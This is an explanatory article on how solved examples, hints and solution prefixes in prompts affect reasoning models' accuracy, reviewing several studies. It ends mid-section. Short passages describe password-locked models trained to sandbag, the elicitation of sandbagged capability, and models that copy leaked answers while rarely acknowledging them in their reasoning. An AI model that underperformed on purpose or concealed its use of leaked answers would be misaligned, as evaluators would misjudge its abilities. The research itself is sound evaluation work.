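# Worked solutions in the prompt: when they help reasoning models and which problems gain most

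## What can be put in the prompt, and what counts as help

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to other text. To test one on mathematics or logic, an evaluator writes a prompt (the text that goes into the model) and checks the answer. In the simplest test, the prompt holds only the problem and some instructions, such as the answer format, and the share of correct answers is the model's *unaided accuracy*. Evaluators and researchers often add solved examples of other problems, a hint, the first steps of the solution, or a full procedure. These additions can raise accuracy by tens of percentage points, but they can also make a score hard to interpret, because the prompt may already contain part of the work the test was meant to measure.

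The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) traces the idea of having models write out intermediate steps to the "scratchpads" of an earlier project on computer programs. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then placed eight solved examples with written-out reasoning before each problem. For instance, an example about tennis balls came before a problem about apples in a cafeteria. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Google's PaLM 540B rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. The prompt behind the lower score also had examples, but with only the answers, so the 39-point gain measures the effect of adding written reasoning to the examples. Nearly all the benefit was on problems with several steps. On one-step problems the model scored 94.1% with or without the written reasoning, while on a multi-step set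 it rose from 42.2% to 94.7%. Later models hardly needed the examples. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, tested 14 models and found that prompts with solved examples did about as well as prompts that only asked for step-by-step reasoning.

### Reasoning models

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) uses the term for OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. It notes that older models such as GPT-4o also write out reasoning, but less effectively, particularly over many steps.

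*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of R1, without giving it human reasoning to imitate. R1-Zero produced 16 responses to each question. A program rewarded correct final answers, with a further reward for keeping to the required format, and the training algorithm made responses that scored above their group's average more likely. As training went on, the responses grew longer, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Such a model reasons at length without an example, and *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that solved examples can even lower its accuracy.

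An *evaluation mode* is the set of conditions under which someone tests a model, such as with reasoning on or off, or guided (with help) or unguided. The choice matters a great deal in mathematics, where Sprague and colleagues saw accuracy on GSM8K differ by as much as 66.9 points between prompts that asked for reasoning and prompts that asked for an immediate answer. A fair comparison of two modes needs prompts that are otherwise identical, which is not always the case.

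### Accuracy, pass@k and elicitation

To score a model, the evaluator adds instructions to the problem, has the model respond, extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one. The response usually varies between attempts because the software running the model picks each successive piece of text partly at random. A model may therefore solve a problem on only one attempt in ten.

For this reason researchers also report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it for Codex, a model that writes computer programs. Codex solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. To estimate pass@k, they drew n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, counted the correct ones (c), and computed

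pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. The result is then averaged over the problems. With ten samples, one of them correct, and k = 5, the formula gives 0.5. A tempting shortcut takes the observed success rate, here 0.1, and computes 1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵, which is 0.41. Chen and colleagues warn that the shortcut is biased. It comes out too low on average, because the curve that turns a success rate into pass@k flattens as the rate rises: an estimate that is too high by chance adds less than an equally large error downwards takes away.

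A high pass@k also needs careful interpretation. Relying on it assumes that something can pick out the correct answer among the k, and guessing can raise the score considerably when few answers are possible. If a problem has seven possible answers, a blind guesser has a 79% chance of getting it right at least once in ten attempts.

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show in a test the ability it has, through prompting, tools or sampling. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists techniques such as prompting a model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and choosing the best of several responses. The institute tests models for dangerous capabilities and worries about underestimating them, because a skilled or malicious user may get more out of a model than the evaluator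 did. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) includes prompts with five solved examples among the existing elicitation methods for models that underperform on purpose.

### One problem with five kinds of help

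The remainder when 3¹⁰⁰ is divided by 7 is 4. The table shows five additions an evaluator could make to a prompt asking for this remainder, starting with the one that reveals least about the problem.

| Kind of help | Text added | Work left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved example | "What remainder does 2⁵¹ leave on division by 5? The powers of 2 leave the remainders 2, 4, 3, 1, and then the list repeats. Since 51 = 12 × 4 + 3, the answer is the third number in the list: 3." | See that the same method fits, and carry it out on new numbers |
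| Procedural hint | "List the remainders of successive powers until they start to repeat. Divide the exponent by the length of the list. The remainder tells you which place in the list to take (if it is 0, take the last)." | Every calculation |
| Hint at the key idea | "3⁶ leaves the remainder 1 on division by 7." | See why this matters, reduce the exponent, work out the power that is left |
| Solution prefix | "On division by 7, the powers of 3 leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, and then the list repeats." | Divide 100 by 6 and find the right place in the list |
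| Full solution without its last line | The solution prefix, followed by: "Since 100 = 16 × 6 + 4, the answer is the fourth number in the list." | Read off the 4 |

A *solved example* is a different problem with its solution, placed before the problem to be solved. A prompt with k solved examples is *k-shot*, and a prompt with none is *zero-shot*. A *procedural hint* is a method or algorithm that applies to the problem, given without the intermediate results. *Hint* on its own means information about the problem itself that leaves part of the solution to the model. A *solution prefix* is the first part of a correct solution to the problem itself, which the model must continue. The longest possible prefix is the full solution without its last line. Some researchers put the prefix in the prompt, and others put it at the start of the model's response.

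Other researchers draw up similar scales. *Scaf-GRPO* (2025) splits a reference solution into the knowledge it needs, a plan, and the numbered steps. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes from the key concept to detailed guidance and forbids any mention of the final answer. The one real disagreement with the table is over solved examples. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes an automatic programming tutor with eight levels of help, and it ranks a worked example of a different problem as more revealing than a description of the approach in words. That seems right when the two problems are closely matched. The example in the table shows the whole method, and a model could follow it line by line with 3 and 7 in place of 2 and 5. An example from another branch of arithmetic would give away almost nothing. The table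 orders help by what the added text contains about the problem at hand, and a solved example contains nothing about it.

The value of a hint also depends on the problem. A model can find in a few lines that 3⁶ leaves the remainder 1, but the key idea in a hard proof may be most of the solution.

Several of these scales come from research on training. If all 16 responses to a question are wrong, none is better than the group average, so the algorithm has nothing to learn from. With some help in the prompt, a few responses succeed. In *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), a model's success rate on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 9.1% with no solution prefix to 79.0% with the full one.

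### What a gain can mean

The *gain* from help is the accuracy with the help minus the unaided accuracy, in percentage points. In the experiment just described, it is 69.9 points. A model that solves 90% of a set unaided can gain at most 10 points, so larger gains on harder sets are partly due to there being more room for improvement.

The same number can reflect different things. The model may already have had the ability but not shown it, perhaps because it misunderstood the required format or answered too early. Researchers can also make a model underperform deliberately. In a standard set-up called "password locking", they train it to answer well only when a certain string appears in the prompt. If a solved example restores the lost accuracy in these cases, it has taught the model little. One sign of hidden ability is a substantial unaided pass@k on problems whose answers are hard to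 guess. A low pass@k is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, since a password-locked model could fail on every unaided attempt.

The model may instead have lacked a piece of information, such as a theorem or the key trick, and been able to do the rest once given it. In that case, the score with help reflects both the model's ability and the contribution of whoever supplied the missing piece.

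The third possibility is that the model copied the answer. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) put the correct answers to AIME problems into the prompt, presented as restricted data that someone had forgotten to remove. The accuracy of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, rose from 17.5% to 70.8%. When the prompt instead attributed the answer to a professor, accuracy was 47.9%. It was only 25.5% when the professor's answer was written as a calculation with two operations left to do. The calculation contained the same information, so most of the gain in the professor version seems to have come from copying a number in the prompt.

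In the same experiment, the leaked answer did not help Gemini-2-Flash solve more of the 100 problems. It got 49 right with the leak and 50 without. Its accuracy appeared to rise by 24 points, from 68.5% to 92.5%, but those percentages seem to count only responses in the required format, which the model often failed to produce. There were 53 valid responses with the leak and 73 without.

A model's reasoning does not reliably show whether it used the help. GPT-4o mentioned the leaked answer in about 3% of its responses, and reasoning models do not reliably disclose help more often. Cornish and Rogers, as reported in *Lie to Me* (2026), gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints, and it acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

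Agrawal and colleagues instead use the model's own probabilities. For each response the model wrote with help, they divide the probability of that response without the help by its probability with it. The ratio is near one where the help made little difference. It is far below one where the model copied a solution from the prompt word for word, and their training method gives that success little credit. They also prove that the ratio averages p/q over all correct responses to a problem, where p is the success rate without help and q the rate with it. For a problem with rates of 9% and 79%, this is about 0.11. The correction makes sense for training, but it does not distinguish between explanations of a gain, because the average depends only on the two success rates. For given rates, it is equally low whether the model copied the answer or worked it out using a fact it had lacked.

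An evaluator who wants to know what a model could do in the wrong hands still needs to distinguish latent abilities from those the model has to learn. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain why for fine-tuning (further training on examples). If an ability is latent, someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring it out. If the model has to learn it, the barrier is higher and easier to predict. They add that accuracy does not cleanly separate the two cases, because both can start from the same unaided score and improve with more data.

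Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, but it raises the same question about who could repeat the result. Facts that help on any task, such as today's date or how a tool works, can fairly go into every prompt, since any user could add them. A hint written for one problem is different, because a user with a new problem has nobody to write it. Anyone who can supply the decisive step of a hard problem has usually done a good part of the work already.

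## Solved examples of other problems

Any user with a new problem can get a solved example without anyone working on that problem, because a program can search a library of old problems for a similar one and copy its solution into the prompt. Solved examples worked very well with earlier models, but *DeepSeek-R1* warns that they consistently lower the accuracy of R1, a reasoning model, though it gives no figures. It recommends describing the problem directly and specifying the format of the answer instead.

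One possible reason is that the usual examples are too crude. Researchers wrote them for weaker models, with solutions of only a few lines. A reasoning model that imitated them would skip the long reasoning it relies on. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation with much better examples.

### Closely matched examples

The examples came from OpenThoughts-114k, a collection of 114,000 problems in mathematics, science, programming and puzzles, with solutions that contain DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning. To choose examples for each test question, Wang and colleagues used a program that turns text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They selected up to three problems whose embeddings were closest to the test question's and put them, with their solutions, before the question in the prompt.

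The team tested five models. Three came from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, the largest with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The other two, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, were *distilled* models, which DeepSeek made by training smaller existing models on R1's output. The questions came from the 2025 AIME and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

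Every model did worse with examples on both tests. On AIME, scores fell by roughly 6 to 16 points with one example and by up to 35 with three. On GPQA, they fell by 1 to 5 points with one example and by 4 to 8 with three. An unfamiliar style of reasoning cannot explain the distilled models' losses, because those models had learned to reason from the same kind of text as the examples.

The length of the examples may partly explain the losses. For AIME, R1's reasoning averaged 6,142 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while a test question averaged 154. The team set a maximum of about 32,000 tokens. If that covered both the prompt and the response, three examples took up more than half of it, and some responses could have run out of room. One example would still have left about 25,000 tokens, so the loss in that case probably has another cause.

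### What goes wrong

Wang and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In one, the model treats the test question as if it were the example. One AIME problem mainly requires counting the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The retrieved example also used the digits 1 to 8, but it asked for two four-digit numbers with the smallest possible difference, and its solution split the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. With this example in the prompt, the model asserted that the digits in the odd positions and the digits in the even positions of the eight-digit number each add up to 18. It skipped the rule needed to solve the problem, that a number is divisible by 11 exactly when these two sums differ by a multiple of 11.

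The assertion happens to be correct. The eight digits add up to 36, so the difference between the two sums is even and must be 0 or 22, the only even multiples of 11 that are small enough. A difference of 22 would require sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10, so both sums are 18. The case shows that the model copied a step without justifying it, but not that this step led to a wrong answer.

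In the other kind of failure, the example contains a useful method but the model does not adapt it to the new problem. In one problem, eight people choose seats in a row of sixteen chairs so that nobody has a neighbour on both sides. The retrieved example also had a rule about neighbours, and its solution listed the forbidden pairs (A and B, B and C, and so on). A list of forbidden triples would have worked here, since the rule excludes three consecutive occupied chairs. The model instead assumed that no two people may sit side by side, which reduces the number of possible sets of eight chairs from 2,907 to 9.

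The model made a similar mistake on a physics question about how far an unstable particle travels before it decays. The example calculated the particle's lifetime at rest, lengthened it to account for time dilation (a fast-moving particle lives longer as measured in the laboratory), and multiplied the result by the speed. The model skipped the time dilation step and so underestimated the distance.

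These cases make both mechanisms plausible, but they do not show how much of the loss each one causes. A model can misread a rule about chairs even when the prompt contains no solved example.

### Removing the example before the answer

A further test located the stage at which the harm occurs. Write x for the question, D for the examples, z for the model's reasoning and y for its final answer. The probability that the model produces a particular piece of reasoning and then a particular answer is

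p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) · p(y | x, z, D).

Here p(z | x, D) is the probability of the reasoning given the question and the examples, and p(y | x, z, D) is the probability of the answer given the question, the reasoning and the examples. Because D appears in both factors, an example could lead to wrong reasoning, or to a wrong answer even after sound reasoning.

Wang and colleagues had two of the models reason with one example in the prompt. They then stopped the response at the end of the reasoning, deleted the example, and had the model write its answer from the question and the reasoning alone, which replaces p(y | x, z, D) with p(y | x, z). Accuracy was higher than with the ordinary one-example prompt but lower than with no example. The example therefore did some of its harm while the model was writing the answer. The rest must have come from worse reasoning, because the answering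 step was the same as in a run without an example.

The paper's own method, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), also leaves the worked solution out of the prompt when the model solves the new problem. The model first compares the two problems without solving the new one. It then reads the example's solution and lists the strategies that are likely to transfer. Finally, it solves the new problem with this list in the prompt. An extended version, I2S+, adds up to three rounds in which the model suggests corrections to its reasoning, reviews them and applies the best one.

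The table shows per cent accuracy on the 2025 AIME. The last two columns show the results of sampling 3 or 32 answers and taking the most common one, a simple alternative that needs no examples.

| Model | Unaided | I2S | I2S+ | Vote of 3 | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 7 billion parameters | 42.0 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 46.7 | 52.0 |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 50.0 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 51.3 | 62.0 |
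| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 36.0 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 39.3 | 44.7 |

I2S+ gained 7 to 10 points on AIME and 3 to 4 on GPQA. Much of this improvement may come from the extra computation. Voting over 32 answers, which processes the question roughly as many times as I2S+, did slightly better on AIME without any example, though I2S+ was ahead on GPQA for two of the three models. For the 14-billion-parameter model on AIME, six of the ten points came from the rounds of correction, in which the example plays no direct part. Self-correction without any example brought the same model to 56.7%, higher than I2S. Running I2S with an unrelated example would show how much the transferred strategies contribute.

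I2S also raised the AIME score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, from 34% to 48%. The reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points, or less than one problem in 30.

### The opposite result, from a very low baseline

A few months earlier, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*. They gave four of DeepSeek's distilled models between zero and five solved examples before each problem of the 2024 AIME. For all four, one example worked at least as well as any other number. It raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.0% to 56.7%, a relative improvement of 467%. The other three models had relative improvements of 248% to 448%.

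Percentages this large are possible only from a very low starting point. The test has 30 problems, and the four models solved one, two, two and three of them without examples. The *DeepSeek-R1* project page lists far higher scores for the same models, also without examples. The table compares the two sets of scores in per cent. It includes a fifth model, which DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama and which Ge's team tested only with five examples.

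| Distilled model | Unaided, published by DeepSeek | Unaided, in the experiment | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 7 billion | 55.5 | 6.7 | 23.3 | 20.0 |
| 14 billion | 69.7 | 6.7 | 36.7 | 33.0 |
| 32 billion | 72.6 | 10.0 | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| 8 billion (Llama) | 50.4 | 36.7 | – | 23.3 |

Even with one example, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 16 points below the accuracy that DeepSeek reports without examples, so the example seems to have made up for a fault in the unaided test.

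The fault seems to have been in the unaided prompt. For the four models in the main comparison, it consisted of the word "Question:", the problem and the word "Answer:", with no instruction to reason and none on where to put the result. On MATH, the models often answered almost at once, with fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning.

On AIME, some responses seem to have had the reverse problem. Without examples in the prompt, the 32-billion-parameter model's responses contained an average of 414 phrases such as "wait" or "let me double-check", compared with 2.6 with five examples. Ge and colleagues interpret this as overthinking, which the examples prevent. But some responses may have got stuck in a loop. The team set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to zero. DeepSeek recommends a temperature of 0.5 to 0.7 for these models, including in benchmark tests, to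 prevent endless repetition. A few looping responses could account for most of the phrases counted.

On some tests, adding a single sentence to the prompt helped nearly as much as adding solved examples. Ending the prompt with "Let's think step by step" raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 42.3% to 75.6%, and five examples raised it to 79.0%. On AIME, the sentence raised accuracy only to 13.3%, while five examples raised it to 43.3%. The examples must have contributed something more on AIME, perhaps a pattern for finishing a long solution.

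The Llama-based model is the most informative, because its unaided accuracy was much closer to DeepSeek's figure. Five examples lowered its accuracy from 36.7% to 23.3% on AIME, from 62.5% to 50.0% on the AMC, an easier American competition, and from 78.2% to 69.1% on GSM8K. They raised its accuracy on the two remaining tests of competition and school mathematics where its unaided score was about 65%, slightly on MATH and by 22 points on questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. The AIME loss is only four problems, but the results for this model are still closer to those of Wang and colleagues than to the large gains in the rest of the table.

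The low baseline could also explain why hard problems gain most. Ge and colleagues report that larger models gain little from examples on easy problems and a great deal on hard ones. With five examples, the 32-billion-parameter model gained half a point on GSM8K, 37 points on MATH and 33 on AIME. A fault in the prompt without examples would produce the same pattern. A capable model can solve a school-level word problem with little reasoning, but a competition problem requires a lot. If the prompt suppresses or disrupts the reasoning, accuracy falls most on the hard problems, and an example that corrects the fault brings the largest gain there, even if it contains nothing useful about hard mathematics.

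### Format and content

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a related fault in tests of ordinary chat models, including the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Widely used scoring software takes the last number in a response as the answer to a GSM8K problem, but the prompt told the models to put the answer in a box, where the software could miss it. When the prompt included solved examples, the models copied the examples' closing phrase, "So the answer is ...", and the software counted more of their correct answers. Part of this benefit remained when the team replaced the questions and solutions in the examples with "xxx" and kept only the closing phrase, but none remained when they replaced the phrase too.

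The team then corrected the scoring so that only better reasoning could raise accuracy. For most recent models, eight examples now did no better than none, even when the team tried several established methods of selecting them. Solutions written by R1 or by a strong Qwen model brought little or no improvement. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" hardly affected the largest model. The examples improved reasoning only in weak or old models, such as Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

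Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples and follow the instructions, but "ignore" may be too strong. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters got almost the same GSM8K score with and without eight examples, but only about half of its errors were on the same problems. It got 91 problems wrong under both prompts, 92 only without the examples and 91 only with them, so adding the examples changed the outcome on 183 problems. Any rewording of the prompt might have a similar effect, so this does not prove that the model used the solutions. It does show that results on individual problems can change a lot while the score stays nearly the same.

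The distinction between format and content explains much of the conflict over reasoning models. Ge and colleagues' prompt without examples left the form of the response open, so an example could add a lot. It seems to have taught the models to reason before answering and to stop afterwards, which goes beyond the answer placement that Cheng's team studied. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the models already scored reasonably well without examples, such as 42% for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME. An example could add little about format, so any harm from its content showed in the scores.

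The distinction does not explain why the content did so much harm. Cheng's chat models lost little from examples written by R1, whereas reasoning models lost 6 to 16 points on AIME from one such example. The AIME problems were harder, their examples were chosen for similarity to each question, and the models had learned to write long chains of reasoning. Any of these differences could explain the larger loss, and none of the three teams varied them one at a time. Cheng's team tested no reasoning models and leaves open what role examples play for them.

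### How many examples to use

In *Precedent-Informed Reasoning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of examples given to reasoning models on 500 mathematics problems from MATH, on GPQA and on LiveCodeBench programming tasks. They chose examples that resembled the test question and had wording the model could easily predict. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of DeepSeek's distilled models, by number of examples.

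| Model and test | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, MATH | 87.0 | 88.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 86.0 | 84.0 |
| 7 billion, GPQA | 41.9 | 40.0 | 42.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 | 54.0 |
| 7 billion, LiveCodeBench | 21.2 | 19.2 | 28.8 | 36.5 | 30.8 | 32.7 |
| 32 billion, MATH | 91.0 | 92.0 | 88.0 | 94.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 |
| 32 billion, GPQA | 64.0 | 46.5 | 66.7 | 55.8 | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| 32 billion, LiveCodeBench | 55.8 | 53.8 | 57.7 | 50.0 | 48.1 | 42.1 |

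The group concludes that the best number of examples depends on the model and the task. On programming, five examples raised the smaller model's score by 12 points and lowered the larger model's by 14. On GPQA, both models did best with five.

Chance probably accounts for some of the variation. The group sampled 100 problems per test, though nearly all the LiveCodeBench percentages are multiples of 1/52, which suggests a smaller sample for that test. With 100 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. Even if the number of examples made no difference, the highest of six such scores would fall in different columns from row to row. The GPQA accuracy of the 32-billion model drops by 17 points with one example, recovers with two and drops again with three, a pattern that is hard to attribute to the number of examples. The group also reports results for a third model, Alibaba's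 QwQ-32B, but they add little. With examples in the prompt, its average response lengths on MATH and GPQA all differ by almost exactly one token from those of the 32-billion distilled model, which looks like a copying error.

The prompts with examples also told the model that it could explore less and check fewer intermediate results. With five examples, the 32-billion-parameter model's average response on GPQA shrank from 9,243 tokens to 3,138. Shorter reasoning was the group's main aim, and this is a large saving if accuracy really held up. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of the examples from that of the instruction.

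The full method in *Precedent-Informed Reasoning* chooses how many examples to show for each question, then briefly trains the model on the prompt with those examples before it answers. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GPQA rose from 36.3% unaided to 56.9% with the selected examples alone, and to 65.2% with the extra training. This baseline is also suspiciously low, since the same model scored 64.0% unaided in the group's smaller experiment and DeepSeek's published figure is 62.1%. Compared with DeepSeek's figure, accuracy was 3 points higher with the full method and 5 points lower with the examples alone.

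The group also tried selecting examples by similarity alone, while keeping the extra training. GPQA accuracy fell from 36.2% with no examples to 21.0%, while LiveCodeBench accuracy rose from 40.0% to 46.2%. The GPQA result fits the idea that a similar-looking problem can mislead a model, but the programming result suggests that similarity sometimes helps.

### Developers' advice and current models

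OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide that covers its o3 and o4-mini models, is less negative about examples than DeepSeek is. It recommends trying a prompt without examples first and adding a few if the requirements for the output are complex. The examples should match the instructions closely, because discrepancies may lead to poor results. The guide advises against asking the model to "think step by step", since it does so anyway. The advice about examples is consistent with the experiments. An example is a good way to show a complicated output format, but reasoning models have gained little from being shown how to solve a different problem.

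None of these experiments includes a frontier model from 2026. The only closed reasoning model is o1-mini, from 2024, and the largest open ones have 32 billion parameters. Newer models may be better at noticing where an example and a question differ, but they may also have even less to learn from the example. An evaluator who wants to use solved examples with a current model needs to run a new comparison. The baseline needs to be a prompt without examples that follows the developer's recommended settings and comes close to the published accuracy. Comparing the baseline with the published accuracy would have revealed a gap of more than 60 points for the 32-billion-parameter model on the 2024 AIME.

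## Hints written by people for hard puzzles

A hint written for a specific problem, unlike a solved example, can supply an idea the model would have missed. In *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured how much such hints help on puzzles from Braingle, a brainteaser website. They also scored the 50 hardest puzzles separately, which gives a first check on whether hints help most on hard problems.

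### The puzzles and the prompts

The team started with the 250 mathematics puzzles and 250 logic puzzles that users of the website Braingle had rated most difficult. College students from a mathematics club removed the ambiguous ones, leaving 242 mathematics puzzles and 236 logic puzzles. The puzzles require little specialised knowledge. In one, the solver must find the highest floor of a 100-storey building from which a billiard ball survives a fall, using as few drops as possible and breaking at most two balls. Some puzzles came with a hint from the website, and the students wrote hints for the others.

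Seven models attempted the puzzles. The strongest were the reasoning models OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The others were the chat model DeepSeek-V3 and three distilled models with 1.5, 14 and 70 billion parameters.

The team tested each model with four prompts. The plain prompt asked the model to write out its reasoning and finish with an answer. The strict prompt also warned that trial and error or unjustified steps would earn no credit. The team calls this the "Math prompt", but used it for the logic puzzles too. The other two prompts were the plain and strict prompts with the hint added. Adding the hint changed little else in the plain prompt, so a difference in format is unlikely to explain the gain, though it could in some of the experiments with solved examples.

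o3 graded every response by comparing it with the human solution. The team checked a random sample of 20 judgments for each model and found no mistakes.

### Gains on all puzzles and on the hardest 50

The table shows the accuracy of the three strongest models in per cent, without and with the hint, and the gain in percentage points.

| Puzzles and prompt | Model | All puzzles | Gain | Hardest 50 | Gain |
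|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, plain | DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8 → 72.4 | 5.6 | 48.0 → 48.0 | 0 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 → 69.2 | 3.2 | 34.0 → 44.0 | 10.0 |
| | o3 | 79.6 → 82.8 | 3.2 | 66.0 → 66.0 | 0 |
| Mathematics, strict | DeepSeek-R1 | 70.2 → 72.8 | 2.6 | 54.0 → 56.0 | 2.0 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.2 → 72.0 | 6.8 | 38.0 → 58.0 | 20.0 |
| | o3 | 79.6 → 81.2 | 1.6 | 64.0 → 68.0 | 4.0 |
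| Logic, plain | DeepSeek-R1 | 44.6 → 49.4 | 4.8 | 26.0 → 32.7 | 6.7 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.2 → 54.0 | 4.8 | 36.0 → 42.0 | 6.0 |
| | o3 | 68.4 → 70.0 | 1.6 | 50.0 → 52.0 | 2.0 |
| Logic, strict | DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4 → 50.6 | 5.2 | 32.0 → 40.0 | 8.0 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.2 → 53.6 | 2.4 | 34.0 → 38.0 | 4.0 |
| | o3 | 71.2 → 74.4 | 3.2 | 54.0 → 54.0 | 0 |

Hints raised accuracy on the full set in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 3.8 points. The comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same puzzles and hints, but such a consistent pattern would be surprising if the hints had no effect.

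The gain was larger on the hardest 50 puzzles in eight of the 12 comparisons, and the average gain on those puzzles was 5.2 points. But individual results varied widely. Gemini with the strict prompt gained 6.8 points across all the mathematics puzzles and 20 on the hardest, while R1 with the plain prompt gained 5.6 points across all of them and none on the hardest. Without this Gemini comparison, the average gain falls to 3.5 points across all puzzles and 3.9 on the hardest.

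The paper's text gives o3's scores on mathematics with the strict prompt and a hint as 88.8% on all puzzles and 80.5% on the hardest, but its results table gives 81.2% and 68.0%. The higher figures may leave out puzzles that o3 did not answer. If it left about 20 of the 250 puzzles unanswered, including eight of the hardest, its correct answers would make up about 88% of all the puzzles it answered and 81% of the hardest ones it answered. The lower figures are the right ones to use here because they come from the same table as the scores without hints.

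### How much of this could be chance

If a model solves a share p of n puzzles, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.5 and n = 50, the standard error is √(0.25 / 50) = 0.071, or about 7 percentage points. The table's scores on the hardest 50 puzzles all have standard errors of 6 to 7 points. This calculation treats the 50 puzzles as a sample from a larger pool of similar ones, which is appropriate when the question is about hard puzzles in general.

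A gain is the difference between two such scores and is less certain than either. If the two scores were independent, its standard error would be √(7² + 7²), or about 10 points. But the same puzzles appear in both tests, so part of the error may cancel out. Suppose that a model solves b puzzles only with the hint and c puzzles only without it. The gain is then (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

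√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

Gemini solved 29 of the 50 puzzles with hints and 19 without, a gain of 20 points. If ten puzzles went from wrong to right and none went from right to wrong, the standard error of the gain is 5.7 points. If 18 went from wrong to right and eight from right to wrong, the gain is the same but its standard error is 9.8 points. The paper does not report how many puzzles changed in each direction. Both numbers may be large, as they were when Cheng's team added solved examples to the prompt.

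Gemini's gain is therefore about two to three and a half standard errors above zero. It probably reflects some real benefit, but picking out the largest of 12 results exaggerates the effect. No other gain on the hardest 50 is more than 10 points. Rewording the prompt from plain to strict, without adding a hint, had effects of a similar size. It moved the three models' scores on the hardest puzzles up or down by 2 to 6 points.

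Cutting a gain's standard error from 10 points to 2.5 would take 16 times as many puzzles, or 800. Sampling each puzzle many times would also help by averaging out the randomness of single attempts, but it would not remove the uncertainty about whether these 50 puzzles are typical.

### Does the gain grow with difficulty?

Hints raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 points on all puzzles and 5.2 points on the hardest 50, but this may not mean that they help more with harder puzzles, because the models had more room to improve on those. Averaged over the 12 comparisons, the models' unaided accuracy was 63% on all puzzles and 45% on the hardest 50. Hints closed about 10% of the gap to a perfect score on the full set and about 9% on the hardest puzzles, so by this measure they were no more effective on the hardest ones.

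The other four models did not gain more on hard puzzles either, averaging 1.8 points on all puzzles and 0.1 on the hardest. Hints lowered DeepSeek-V3's score on the hardest 50 by between 2 and 10 points in all four comparisons, although they raised its overall score in three. By contrast, with the strict prompt the 14-billion-parameter model gained 16 points on the hardest logic puzzles and 2.4 on all logic puzzles. Across all seven models, the average gain was 2.7 points on the full set and 2.3 on the hardest puzzles.

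Website users' ratings determined which puzzles counted as hardest. These ratings separate the puzzles only weakly, because the collection contains only puzzles that users found difficult. On a scale from 1 to 4, the mathematics puzzles have an average rating of 2.80 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The ratings are somewhat related to difficulty for models, since o3's unaided mathematics score was 14 points lower on the hardest 50 than on the full set. But a puzzle that is tedious for a person may be easy for a program that can check hundreds of cases.

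A better test would group the puzzles by the model's unaided accuracy over many attempts, then measure the gain on new attempts. A model that fails a puzzle once may solve it on the next try without help, so if researchers selected puzzles by a single failure and used that same failure as the baseline, hints would appear to help even if they did nothing.

### Other ways a hint could raise the score

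Han and colleagues interpret the gains as evidence that the hints supplied insights the models lacked. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

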